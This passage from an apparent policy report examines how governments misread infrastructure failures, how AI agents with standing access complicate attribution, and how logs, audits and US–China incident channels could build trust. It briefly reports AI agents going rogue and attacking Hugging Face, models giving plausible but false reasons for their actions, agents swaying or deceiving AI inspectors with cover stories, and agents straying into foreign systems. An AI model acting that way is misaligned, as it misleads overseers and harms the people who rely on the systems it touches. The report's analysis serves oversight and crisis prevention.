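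The FAA had been through a similar episode in January 2023, when a system that sends safety notices to pilots failed and departures stopped across the country. The White House said there was no evidence of a cyberattack "at this point" (Snopes (2023)), and President Biden told reporters that officials did not know the cause (Fortune (2023)). Contract workers had accidentally deleted files (Montana Public Radio, *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026)). The 2023 failure may have made officials quicker to suspect a contractor in 2026.

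Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025. Spain's grid operator ruled out a cyberattack on its own systems the next day, but a judge opened an inquiry into possible sabotage, and the Spanish government kept the possibility open for seven weeks. In June the government blamed a voltage surge that the grid had failed to control. Spain had no obvious suspect and was not in a confrontation with any nearby state, so it could wait for the findings.

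With Stuxnet, Iran made the opposite error and took an attack for equipment failure. The program changed the speed of Iran's centrifuges while playing recordings of normal operation to the control room, so engineers saw the machines break for no apparent reason. They reportedly blamed faulty parts and one another. A security company in Belarus discovered the program in 2010 while examining a customer's computer that kept restarting, and researchers took months to work out its purpose. As long as Iran thought its equipment was faulty, it had no reason to retaliate or to look for an intruder.

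None of these mistakes led to retaliation, which is some comfort. But the cases are known only because they became public, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such mistakes happen. False alarms that engineers recognise within the hour seldom reach a newspaper, and the list cannot include attacks that are still mistaken for equipment failures.

### What put the mistakes right

| Case | First suspicion | What corrected it | Approximate time |
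|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Sunrise, 1998 | Iraq | Tracing the traffic to its source | Weeks |
| Stuxnet, discovered 2010 | Faulty centrifuges | Outside researchers who took the program apart | Many months |
| Illinois, 2011 | Russian hackers | Logs, a site visit, a talk with the contractor | 13 days |
| Vermont, 2016 | Russian hackers | Checking the laptop and the list of addresses | Days |
| FAA, 2023 | Possible cyberattack | Finding the deleted files | About a week |
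| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Possible cyberattack | Records from the grid and power stations | One day for the operator, seven weeks for the government |
| Ground stop, 2026 | Possible cyberattack or AI fault | Tracing the flood to two sites | About a day, with a preliminary root cause after 18 days |

The Illinois log led to the mistake and also helped to correct it. It showed only one login from an unexpected country in five months, so that login seemed important. An AI agent with standing access would leave far more entries. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent logs in every ten minutes to check a pump, and that one login in 1,000 passes through a data centre in a country the operator does not expect. Over 150 days it would log in 21,600 times, including about 22 times from an unexpected country, or roughly once a week. Whenever the pump broke, a repairman could find a suspicious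 login from the past few days. That login would be very weak evidence of an attack, but the repairman would need to know how common such logins were to see this.

Agents can also improve logs, because software can record the reason for every action more reliably than people do if the operator requires it. Mimlitz's login left a username and an address in the log, but the reason for it was only in two people's memories. If the district had used just-in-time access, the repairman would have found the district's own request next to the Russian address.

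An agent makes it harder to find someone who can explain a login. Mimlitz remembered the holiday and the phone call, and he was willing to talk. A contractor whose agent logs in 144 times a day won't remember any one visit, and the company that supplies the model may not know either, as in the Medicare case. Asking the agent may not help, because a language model can produce a plausible reason unrelated to what it did. Investigators would need its stored instructions and commands, and a named person with the authority to release them at night or across a border.

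More time helped in every case, but an agent that keeps working during an investigation may spoil the evidence. The burned-out pump in Illinois stayed as it was until the federal team arrived. An agent might restart a failed pump, change its settings and overwrite the faulty configuration before anyone copied it. Operators can avoid this by freezing the agent's permissions after a serious failure, if conventional controls can take over. But an AI system could also speed up the search for a cause by reading millions of log entries in minutes. The FAA needed hours to locate its two routers, and Duffy thought better monitoring by L3Harris would have shortened the stop.

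Silence from possible attackers has always been weak evidence that a failure was an accident, and AI agents make it weaker. When an agent causes a failure by acting without orders, nobody claims responsibility because nobody ordered an attack. Intelligence agencies also listen for people planning or celebrating an attack. If AI agents do most of the planning, fewer people need to talk about it, so agencies may hear nothing whether the cause is an accident, an AI agent acting without orders or a covert operation.

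Agents could also lead more operators to mistake an attack for a malfunction, as Iran did with Stuxnet. An operator that has seen its own agent make harmless but puzzling changes will be inclined to blame the agent for the next one. An intruder who takes over the agent's account can exploit this by making small changes that resemble the agent's usual mistakes. The operator might then retrain or replace the agent several times, as Iran replaced its centrifuges, without checking whether anyone else was using the account.

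## Telling other states what agents can do

The Illinois water district could have ended its false alarm by calling its own contractor. If an unexplained agent belongs to another country, the explanation has to come from that country's government, which would deny an attack whether or not it had ordered one. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in November 2026 that if AI agents accessed sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A government can prepare by telling rivals in advance what its agents may do and by keeping records that could later support its account.

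### Why a rival may not believe the truth

Suppose a company runs a maintenance agent in a neighbouring state's power grid under contract. During a dispute, the company's government announces that the agent is only there for maintenance. This is true, but the neighbour learns almost nothing from it, because the government gives up nothing by saying it and would say the same if it planned to use the agent for sabotage. Scholars call such statements cheap talk. Quek explains in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that people cannot credibly reveal what only they know if others know they have an incentive to bluff.

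A costly signal has consequences that would deter a dishonest government from imitating it. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders tie their hands if they arrange to suffer later for breaking a commitment, for example by making it in public so that voters will punish a retreat. They sink costs if they pay at once, as when a country mobilises its troops.

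Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, adapt Fearon's model from threats to reassurance. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, but the same reasoning applies to a maintenance agent. In the model, a government is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. Let *V* be what an aggressive government would gain by breaking its promise, and *m* what breaking it would cost. It keeps the promise only if

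*m* ≥ *V*

Both kinds of government make the promise, so the neighbour cannot use it to tell which kind it faces. If *m* is high enough, the neighbour does not need to know, because neither kind would break the promise.

As an invented example, suppose that causing a blackout in a neighbouring state would be worth 50 to an aggressive government, and that being caught breaking its promise not to do so would cost it 80 in lost contracts and sanctions. The government will keep its promise if it expects to be caught. But if the neighbour has only a 50 per cent chance of proving who was responsible, the expected cost falls to 40, which is less than the gain from sabotage. The chance of proof would have to be at least 50/80, or 62.5 per cent, to deter it. Good records raise that chance, so they can make a promise more believable before anything has gone wrong. Lost contracts may also matter more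 than angry voters, since Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary.

Sunk costs are less useful for reassurance. If the government spends 20 on a conspicuous safety programme, an aggressive government will spend the same 20 to win trust worth 50 to it. For this reason, other states learn nothing from sunk costs in Patell and Guest's model. A large enough deposit, which the government recovers only if it keeps its promise, would work better.

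Cheap talk still has some value. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) models threatened states that can look for allies, build up arms or strike first, and finds that cheap talk can then change what states believe about each other's intentions. This probably helps threats more than reassurances, because only threats invite those responses. Patell and Guest think that reassurance repeated over a long period still provides weak evidence and can help to show that a government's aims have not changed.

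### What a state could reveal

The least revealing option is to publish doctrine, the general rules for what a state's agents may do. The US Defense Department has a public directive on autonomy in weapons, and AI companies publish model specifications, which describe how their models should behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to American specifications. Doctrine proves only what a state has promised, though attackers learn very little from it. It can also alarm rivals, who might take a revised weapons directive as a sign of new capabilities. The White House's published plan to use agents for "disruption" has already given them grounds for suspicion. Military doctrine also does not cover private companies, whose technology a rival may regard as the state's own. Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind,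 as part of American state power.

A government could go further and list the kinds of system in which its agents may act. It might declare that its companies' agents abroad forecast demand and plan maintenance, but never operate protective breakers. The declaration would not prove this, but if an agent were then found on a protective breaker, the government could not explain it as part of the agent's declared work. A list of sites would help an attacker choose targets, whereas a list of kinds of system reveals little. It can still reveal something, since a rival who sees that it excludes one ordinary-looking type of telecoms network may guess that such networks carry military warnings. States have exchanged more sensitive lists. India and Pakistan have given each other the locations of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them.

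Agent identities that another government can check would help the engineer at the substation more directly. A neighbour that found an agent could ask the other government whether it vouched for the agent's key. A match would prove who had issued the identity, but not what the agent was doing or whether someone had stolen its key. A missing identity would prove even less, because stray agents and spies would both lack one. A full directory of identities would show an attacker how many agents each operator used and who supplied them. Answering one query at a time would avoid this, but each query would tell the other government what the neighbour had found.

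Border officers already check the digital signatures on foreign passports, using a directory run by a UN agency. In September 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, produced a draft on identities and permissions for agents. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that the draft is unfinished and creates no legal duty. Governments would also have to agree on whose signatures to accept.

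An outside audit would reveal much more, because auditors could examine an agent's permissions, instructions and records. They could establish what the agent was able to do at the time of the audit, but would also learn where the operator's defences were weak. AI companies have begun to allow audits on restrictive terms. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes one that ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one person to OpenAI. Staff accompanied the visitors, who used company-issued devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could remove sensitive information from the broad summary released to the public.

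OpenAI also set the terms when Wijk and colleagues investigated the attack on Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI limited their investigation to one week of the two-month incident. Other American researchers could still learn a good deal from that week, but a rival government would ask what had happened during the rest of the incident.

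The most revealing option is to show the rival the logs, sealed so that any later change is visible. Each entry includes a short fingerprint calculated from the previous entry, so an altered entry no longer matches those after it. If the state deposits the latest fingerprint with a third party every day, it also cannot rewrite the whole chain undetected. The deposits reveal almost nothing about the logs' contents. After an incident, the state opens the relevant entries and the rival checks them against the fingerprints.

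A match proves that nobody has changed the entries since the deposit, but not that the log was complete or true. In an experiment Zhao cites, such a chain detected none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications when applied to a log kept by an agent's own software, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28. Few operators could offer even a chained log of the first kind today. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) and *NovaFabric* (2026) propose sealed alternatives.

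### A breaker opened by mistake

In an invented case, two states share a power line during a border dispute. At 02:14, an AI agent at a substation in the eastern state opens a breaker and cuts off power to a city in the western state. The eastern government says the agent was isolating an overheated transformer and opened the wrong breaker because it used an old network diagram. These records would support that account.

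| Record | Who keeps it | What it would show | Why the western state might doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job request, 02:05 | Eastern company's work-order system | An engineer asked for a repair | The overheating could be a pretext |
| Permission, 02:06 | Permission server | The agent could open any breaker in that part of the substation until 02:45 | A saboteur would want a permission that broad |
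| Diagram the agent read, 02:12 | Agent's log, with the file's fingerprint | The diagram wrongly showed the cross-border line as out of service | Someone could have left the old diagram there on purpose |
| Command to open the breaker, 02:14 | Gateway in front of the controller | Which breaker the agent opened, and when | It does not explain why |
| Loss of power, 02:14 | Western company's own meters | The timing matches the command | Little reason to doubt it |
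| All instructions to the agent in the previous 30 days | Agent's log and the supplier's servers | No instruction mentioned the line | An order could have come by telephone, or somebody could have left it out |

The diagram and the instructions matter most, because the diagram offers an innocent explanation and the instructions show no sign of another cause. The command and the meter readings show only what happened, which both governments already know.

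Zhao's method determines which claims such records can support. Before anyone reads the records, the parties specify the exact claim, the actions and period it covers, which records will be used and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The records may support the claim, contradict it, or leave it undecidable. The eastern state could probably support the claim that every breaker the agent opened that month was covered by a permission an engineer had approved.

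The claim that nobody ordered the blackout is much harder to support. The company may have forgotten to update the diagram, or an intelligence officer may have telephoned the engineer and asked for the old diagram to stay in place and for a repair at 02:05. Both histories would leave identical records, and Zhao proves that no sound rule can return a definite verdict when the same records fit one history in which the claim is true and another in which it is false. An instruction in the records to black out the city would therefore disprove the eastern account, but no number of innocent entries can prove it.

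To deal with missing entries, Zhao proposes a second record, kept by someone the audited party does not control. Inside a company, the team that runs the mail server or the permission server can keep it. Between states, such a team may not be independent enough, because the eastern government could pressure every team in the eastern company. The western meters are independent enough, and so are the records of a foreign supplier's agent if the operator who hired it keeps them on its own gateway.

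The eastern state could also rerun the agent with the same diagram and job request. If the agent opened the wrong breaker in 30 of 100 runs, that error could explain the blackout without a secret order. But if the true rate was one in 1,000, 100 runs would have about a 90 per cent chance of showing no error at all. The western state would also want to run the test itself, so it would need the model and the grid diagram.

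Records can reduce suspicion even if they cannot settle whether a blackout was ordered. Suppose the eastern state could produce records like these after 90 per cent of real faults and, by faking or careful planning, after 15 per cent of ordered blackouts. If the western government put the chance of a deliberate order at 50 per cent before seeing the records, they should lower its estimate to about 14 per cent. If the dispute had already raised its estimate to 90 per cent, the same records would lower it only to 60 per cent.

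### Promises about a tool that takes new orders

Patell and Guest give two reasons why a sincere promise of restraint might not last. A government that gains enough power may stop caring about sanctions or its reputation. Its aims may also change, because new leaders take office or the old ones change their minds.

Growing power matters much less for infrastructure agents than for the very powerful AI that Patell and Guest have in mind. A state that had blacked out a neighbour's city would still need trade and allies, so the threat of penalties would still be effective. Changing aims matter more, because a single new instruction can change what a maintenance agent is for, while a government's aims usually change over months or years. Nuclear technology can also be turned to a new purpose, though more slowly. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied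 for peaceful use.

A promise about what an agent can do is worth more than one about its purpose. Patell and Guest discuss a comparable idea for weapons with built-in limits. A weapon that fires only after an enemy attack has to recognise an attack, and either side may try to deceive it. A geographical limit is simpler, because the weapon only has to detect where it is. For a maintenance agent, the equivalent is a limit on its permissions. An engineer can test whether an account can open a breaker, but nobody can test whether an agent will ever take part in an attack. An operator that sets the limit on its own equipment does not have to trust the supplier's government, and a new instruction from abroad cannot widen the limit.

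They also suggest that the United States could keep some of its AI chips in a country it does not control, so that the country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. An operator that runs a foreign supplier's agent on its own premises has some of the same leverage, because it can disconnect the agent at any time.

These ideas do not help with agents that a state sends in secret. Patell and Guest point out that a rival would need to verify both that the known AI systems comply and that no unknown ones exist. For very powerful AI, finding unknown systems might mean tracking large amounts of computing power. But a hacking agent may need only a few rented servers, which such a search would miss.

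In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using AI inspectors to check facilities without exposing their secrets. The inspectors would read code and commands on site and report little more than whether a facility was complying, whereas a human inspector might learn or leak sensitive information. They call the idea speculative, and they designed it for projects that might produce dangerous new AI models. One advantage for a power grid is that the operator could delete the AI inspector after the visit, while a human inspector would remember the network diagram.

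The investigation of the Hugging Face attack partly tested AI-assisted inspection, with discouraging results. METR used AI models to help analyse the agents' records. Its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that the agents' own reasoning often swayed the analysis, which he called "very credulous". An agent with a prepared cover story might deceive an AI inspector in the same way. Both governments would also have to trust whoever built the inspector.

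The proposed AI inspectors would look for projects that take months and fill large buildings, but an operator could give a maintenance agent new orders a minute after an inspector left. To catch this, the inspector would have to stay and watch every change to the agent's instructions or permissions. It would then be a foreign AI agent with standing access to the grid, and even read-only access would show it much of the information a spy would want.

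### The case for secrecy

An attacker could use a map of where agents work and what they may change to choose which accounts to steal. Shared logs would reveal network addresses, staff names and how quickly the operator reacts to a fault. A government that discloses this information to reassure one rival must assume that others will obtain it.

Secrecy can also deter. Suppose an attacker needs to disable ten substations at once, and one in five substations has a monitoring agent that would catch the intrusion. If the attacker does not know which substations have agents, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. If the government publishes the locations, the attacker can choose ten unmonitored substations.

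This argument weighs heavily against publishing locations but only weakly against publishing general facts. If the government announced only that one substation in five had a monitoring agent, the attacker's chance would still be 11 per cent, and the announcement might deter attackers who had assumed there were no agents. Uncertainty can also frighten a neighbour that had no plan to attack.

### What the United States will share

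At the end of a summit with President Xi on 26 September 2026, President Trump said that the United States was leading China in AI by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up" because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Two days earlier, Trump had written that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026).

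Trump was talking about America's technological lead, not about maintenance agents. His statement makes it very unlikely that Chinese inspectors could examine an American model or rerun one of its mistakes. It does not obviously rule out listing the kinds of system in which agents work, or confirming or denying one agent's identity. The two governments agreed at the same summit to set up an incident channel, and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that he expected them to exchange methods for testing new models. The current limit on sharing therefore seems to lie somewhere between general information and access to the models.

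Patell and Guest also answer the objection that reassurance is a concession. They argue that reassuring other countries serves a country's own interests if it makes them less likely to attack, and that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war. This argument is stronger for disclosing limits on agents than for disclosing how the models work, since revealing how they work could reduce the United States' lead.

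Partial disclosure could stay within Trump's limit. Each government would list the kinds of foreign systems its companies' agents work in, answer queries about particular identities, and have the companies deposit daily fingerprints of their logs with a third party. After an incident, the government would disclose only the log entries for the equipment and period in question. In the breaker case, the western state would see the records of one repair and a month of instructions to one agent, but not a map of the eastern grid.

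The main weakness of this arrangement is that a government could open only the entries that helped its case. The two states could reduce this problem by applying Zhao's rule and agreeing in peacetime which records they would open after which kinds of incident. A state's refusal would then count as evidence against it. But some refusals would have an innocent reason, for example if the substation also supplied a military command post. Governments would probably insist on exempting such shared systems, even though a misreading would be most dangerous there.

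## What confidence-building measures exist and how they have worked

An explanation of what an agent did can calm a rival government only if it arrives before that government has reached its own conclusion. States have set up several ways to pass on such explanations, from a teleprinter line between Washington and Moscow to a UN list of officials to call about cyber incidents. The newest is a channel for AI incidents, which the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create. How well any of them works is hard to measure because, as Ruhl (2024) points out in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, most crisis messages stay secret and nobody can rerun a crisis without the hotline.

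### Hotlines and rules for warships

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The Soviet embassy in Washington gave its reports to a telegraph messenger, and Ruhl quotes the ambassador's recollection that the staff could only pray the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. The two governments agreed to set up a direct line in June 1963. The line carried text instead of speech so that each side could translate exactly and think before replying. Operators tested it every hour.

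The hotline proved its value in the Six-Day War of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet and could have taken the launch for American entry into the war. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. If a company's AI agent strayed into a foreign power grid, the company's government would similarly want to explain what had happened before the other side had to guess.

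In December 1979 President Carter used the Washington-Moscow hotline to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The equipment worked, but Leonid Brezhnev replied with a cover story that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet help, which Carter publicly dismissed as false.

A 1971 agreement is a closer model for AI agents because it specified what the two governments had to tell each other. If there was a risk of nuclear war, each promised to notify the other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and of signs of interference with its missile-warning systems. The side whose weapon was involved had to try to make it harmless. Either side could also ask the other for information. Ruhl proposes an equivalent agreement for AI.

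The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships and aircraft had been harassing one another, and some had collided. The agreement banned simulated attacks, set out signals for ships to show what they were doing, and required advance notice of dangerous exercises. The two navies met every year to review complaints. In 1985, US Navy Secretary John Lehman said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s. They did not stop altogether, and in February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

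Under the naval agreement, captains could usually see which ship had come too close, and they had photographs and radar tracks to argue over at the annual meeting, but an engineer who finds an agent on a controller may not know whose it is. The agreement's signals are therefore the part most worth copying. The equivalent for agents would be an identity that another government can check. According to Ruhl, the US National Security Commission on AI suggested a similar agreement for incidents involving autonomous systems, and CNAS worked it out in more detail with money from a fund that Ruhl manages.

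### Contacts for cyber incidents

In June 2013 the United States and Russia set up three communication channels for cyber incidents. Their technical response teams would exchange data about malicious software. Formal notices would go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which were staffed round the clock and already exchanged messages about arms control. The White House cyber coordinator would have a direct telephone line to a senior official of Russia's Security Council.

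The best-known use of the centres came on 31 October 2016, when the Obama administration used them to warn Russia not to interfere further in the presidential election. Hackers had by then stolen and leaked thousands of Democratic Party emails. The link carried the warning promptly, but Russia's reply was reportedly noncommittal, and there is no good evidence that the warning changed what Russia did. The episode also didn't test how well the link would work for an accident, because the administration was accusing Russia of something deliberate.

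The political talks built around such links have been fragile. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a Russian official said that Washington had closed a newer channel for discussing cyber security. Routine notices lasted longer. When Russia stopped sending data under the last nuclear arms treaty in 2023, it said it would continue to announce its missile launches. This suggests that an AI incident channel would be more likely to survive a dispute if it relied on routine notices rather than meetings.

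The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include the United States, Russia and Ukraine, adopted sixteen voluntary cyber measures in 2013 and 2016. The measures ask members to name an official whom others can contact, and allow them to request consultations if they fear a misunderstanding. Members have named contacts and checked that messages get through. However, the measures did not prevent Russia from releasing NotPetya in 2017, and there is little public sign that any government has used the consultations to settle a serious incident.

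The United Nations extended contact points worldwide in May 2024 with a directory that more than 100 states have joined. The UN secretariat periodically messages the listed officials to see whether they reply. These checks matter because messages can go unread for hours, as when OpenAI's notice about the Medicare portal sat in a mailbox that staff opened once a day. The directory would at least have given an American official a named contact in Canberra, but it does not ensure that the person who answers knows anything about AI agents or has the authority to act.

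The UN also has a norm on critical infrastructure. In 2015 a group of experts from twenty governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed that a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaks its legal obligations and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. The General Assembly endorsed the group's report on 23 December 2015, the same day that hackers cut power to parts of Ukraine.

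The norm is voluntary and has two gaps where agents are concerned. It covers only intentional harm, so a state whose agent trips a breaker by mistake has not violated it. It also doesn't clearly cover hidden access that does no damage, so Volt Typhoon's footholds may not violate it either. Under a more useful companion norm, states should respond when another government asks for help stopping malicious activity from their territory against its critical infrastructure. That government could ask for help without first proving that anyone had ordered the intrusion.

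### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China opened a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and another between their militaries in 2008, but the hotlines have a poor record in crises.

The worst example came soon after the first line opened, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, and killed three people. The American government said that its planners had used an out-of-date map and mistaken the building for a Yugoslav supply office. President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call for about a week. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, and Beijing suspended military talks. The United States later paid compensation, but many Chinese people never believed the explanation. A government that blamed a blackout on an old network diagram would be giving nearly the same explanation.

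In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided, Chinese officials left the American ambassador's calls unanswered for hours. In February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, said in 2021 that the hotline between the two countries had rung for hours in an empty room.

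Analysts usually give two reasons. The first is that Chinese officers may not be allowed to say anything until the leadership has decided on a position, which takes longest in a crisis. The second is that Beijing suspects a reliable crisis line would encourage American forces to take more risks near its coast. Both reasons would apply to a call about an AI agent, and neither has much to do with equipment.

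Ruhl describes one call that did get through. In 2020, American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack, and General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly used the military line to tell his counterpart that there would be none. No aircraft had crashed and no public was demanding an apology, which probably made it easier for the Chinese general to answer.

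The Chinese and US militaries have been talking more recently. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that a working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and that naval officers reviewed their rules for encounters at sea later that month. According to CBS News, the two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. Regular contact may make officers more willing to answer each other in a crisis, but no serious crisis has tested this yet.

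### The US–China incident channel

American and Chinese officials first met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. A few weeks later, Ruhl proposed that the two countries set up a dedicated AI hotline or agree to use existing lines for AI incidents. The proposal covered civilian as well as military systems. In one of its scenarios, a model in a third country starts behaving strangely and tries to enter systems linked to critical infrastructure, and Washington and Beijing have minutes to work together. Ruhl also wanted each government to tell the other about large training runs and new military AI systems.

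Xiao (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, notes in the essay *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* that the governments held no official AI talks between the Geneva meeting and the agreement to resume them two years later, in May 2026. President Trump visited Beijing that month, and the two presidents agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The brief announcement did not mention incidents.

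*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed the channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. His main counterpart was He Lifeng, a vice-premier who handles trade. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The economic officials already had a working relationship, but they do not run power grids or investigate intrusions.

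The governments announced the agreement at the end of President Xi's visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ slightly.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
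| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese announcement kept the usual one. The difference is probably harmless, but it could cause trouble if officials later had to decide whether the small model inside a pump controller counted as super intelligence.

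In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to discuss testing methods and how to keep people in command of advanced models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that he described the channel as a way for either government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. His account does not clearly provide for cases in which an engineer finds an unknown agent and her government needs to ask the other about it.

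#### The Shenzhen meeting

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. Bessent gave a more specific account on American television the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying both sides agreed that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved.

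China has not publicly confirmed that version. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control but no limits on military systems. It adds that President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would go well beyond that agreement. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained what counts as a major operation, how much human involvement is enough, or how anyone would check.

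Even as Bessent interprets it, the understanding may not cover the agents that worry grid operators, because a state that hides an agent in a rival's substation in peacetime has not obviously begun a major military operation. Human involvement is also an easy standard to meet. The Chinese hackers who used Claude in 2025 would have met it, since people approved each important step.

#### Whether the channel works yet

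The next round of the AI dialogue was due in November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reports that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th and were preparing for it within the trade consultations. No other outlet appears to have given that date, although on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as due that month. By 5 December, neither government seems to have announced that the meeting had taken place or that the channel was operating.

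A government that discovered an AI agent in its grid today could not count on the channel. It would have to use the 1998 line, the military line or an embassy. The officials may still have met quietly, and an alert line can work without publicity.

Expectations were modest. VOA, the American state broadcaster, reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion that the results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship currently allows. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic short-term goal was for the countries to discuss how each sees the risks.

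### What the governments have not settled

EconoTimes found in mid-November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, whose article EconoTimes summarises, argues that without shared criteria and a common understanding of the response, a government could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

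The experts who spoke to VOA had different incidents in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divided incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. None of them offered a complete rule, and which incidents count depends heavily on whose suggestion is used.

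| Event | Unauthorised access (Triolo) | Serious harm (Chan) | Type of incident (Sisson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent enters a statistics portal | Notify | Probably no notice | Research accident |
| Unknown agent changes two substation settings, power stays on | Notify | No notice | Unclear until someone finds the cause |
| Stray agent shuts down a hospital | Notify | Notify | Research accident, if it was in training or a test |
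| Licensed foreign maintenance agent blacks out a town by mistake | No notice, because it had permission | Notify | Neither |

A threshold based on harm would exclude the substation case, which involves no damage but could easily raise suspicion. One based on unauthorised access would exclude the licensed agent and could also produce too many notices. Suppose agents from one country stray into the other's systems 500 times a year and touch control equipment in five of those cases (both figures are invented). If every case went to senior officials, they would receive about ten notices a week and soon stop reading them.

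The governments could avoid this by handling notices at two levels. Technical staff would exchange all 500 notices, and the five that involved control equipment would also go to a senior official within the hour. Sisson similarly suggests that an incident affecting nuclear command or comparably critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. Triolo thinks the technical staff could work in existing AI safety institutes or new regulators. They would need to work nights and weekends, and they would need phone numbers for the people who run waterworks, which an AI institute may not have.

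A government also cannot report incidents that its companies have not told it about. Triolo argues that the United States and China would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Under Chinese rules in force since November 2025, an operator of critical infrastructure must report a significant cyber incident in its own networks within an hour. In the United States, no federal law required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. Since January 2026, a California law has required developers of the largest models to report certain safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but its definition of these incidents centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. If an American research agent strayed into a Chinese grid company's network, the company might therefore report it to Beijing long before the developer told Washington.

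The duties after an alert may be the easiest part to write, because the 1971 agreement could serve as a model. The state whose agent is involved would stop the agent, keep its records and answer questions. The state that receives the notice would confirm receipt and say whether the equipment is safe. The receiving state is unlikely to promise not to retaliate, but it could promise to question the other state before retaliating.

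### A notice for the first hour

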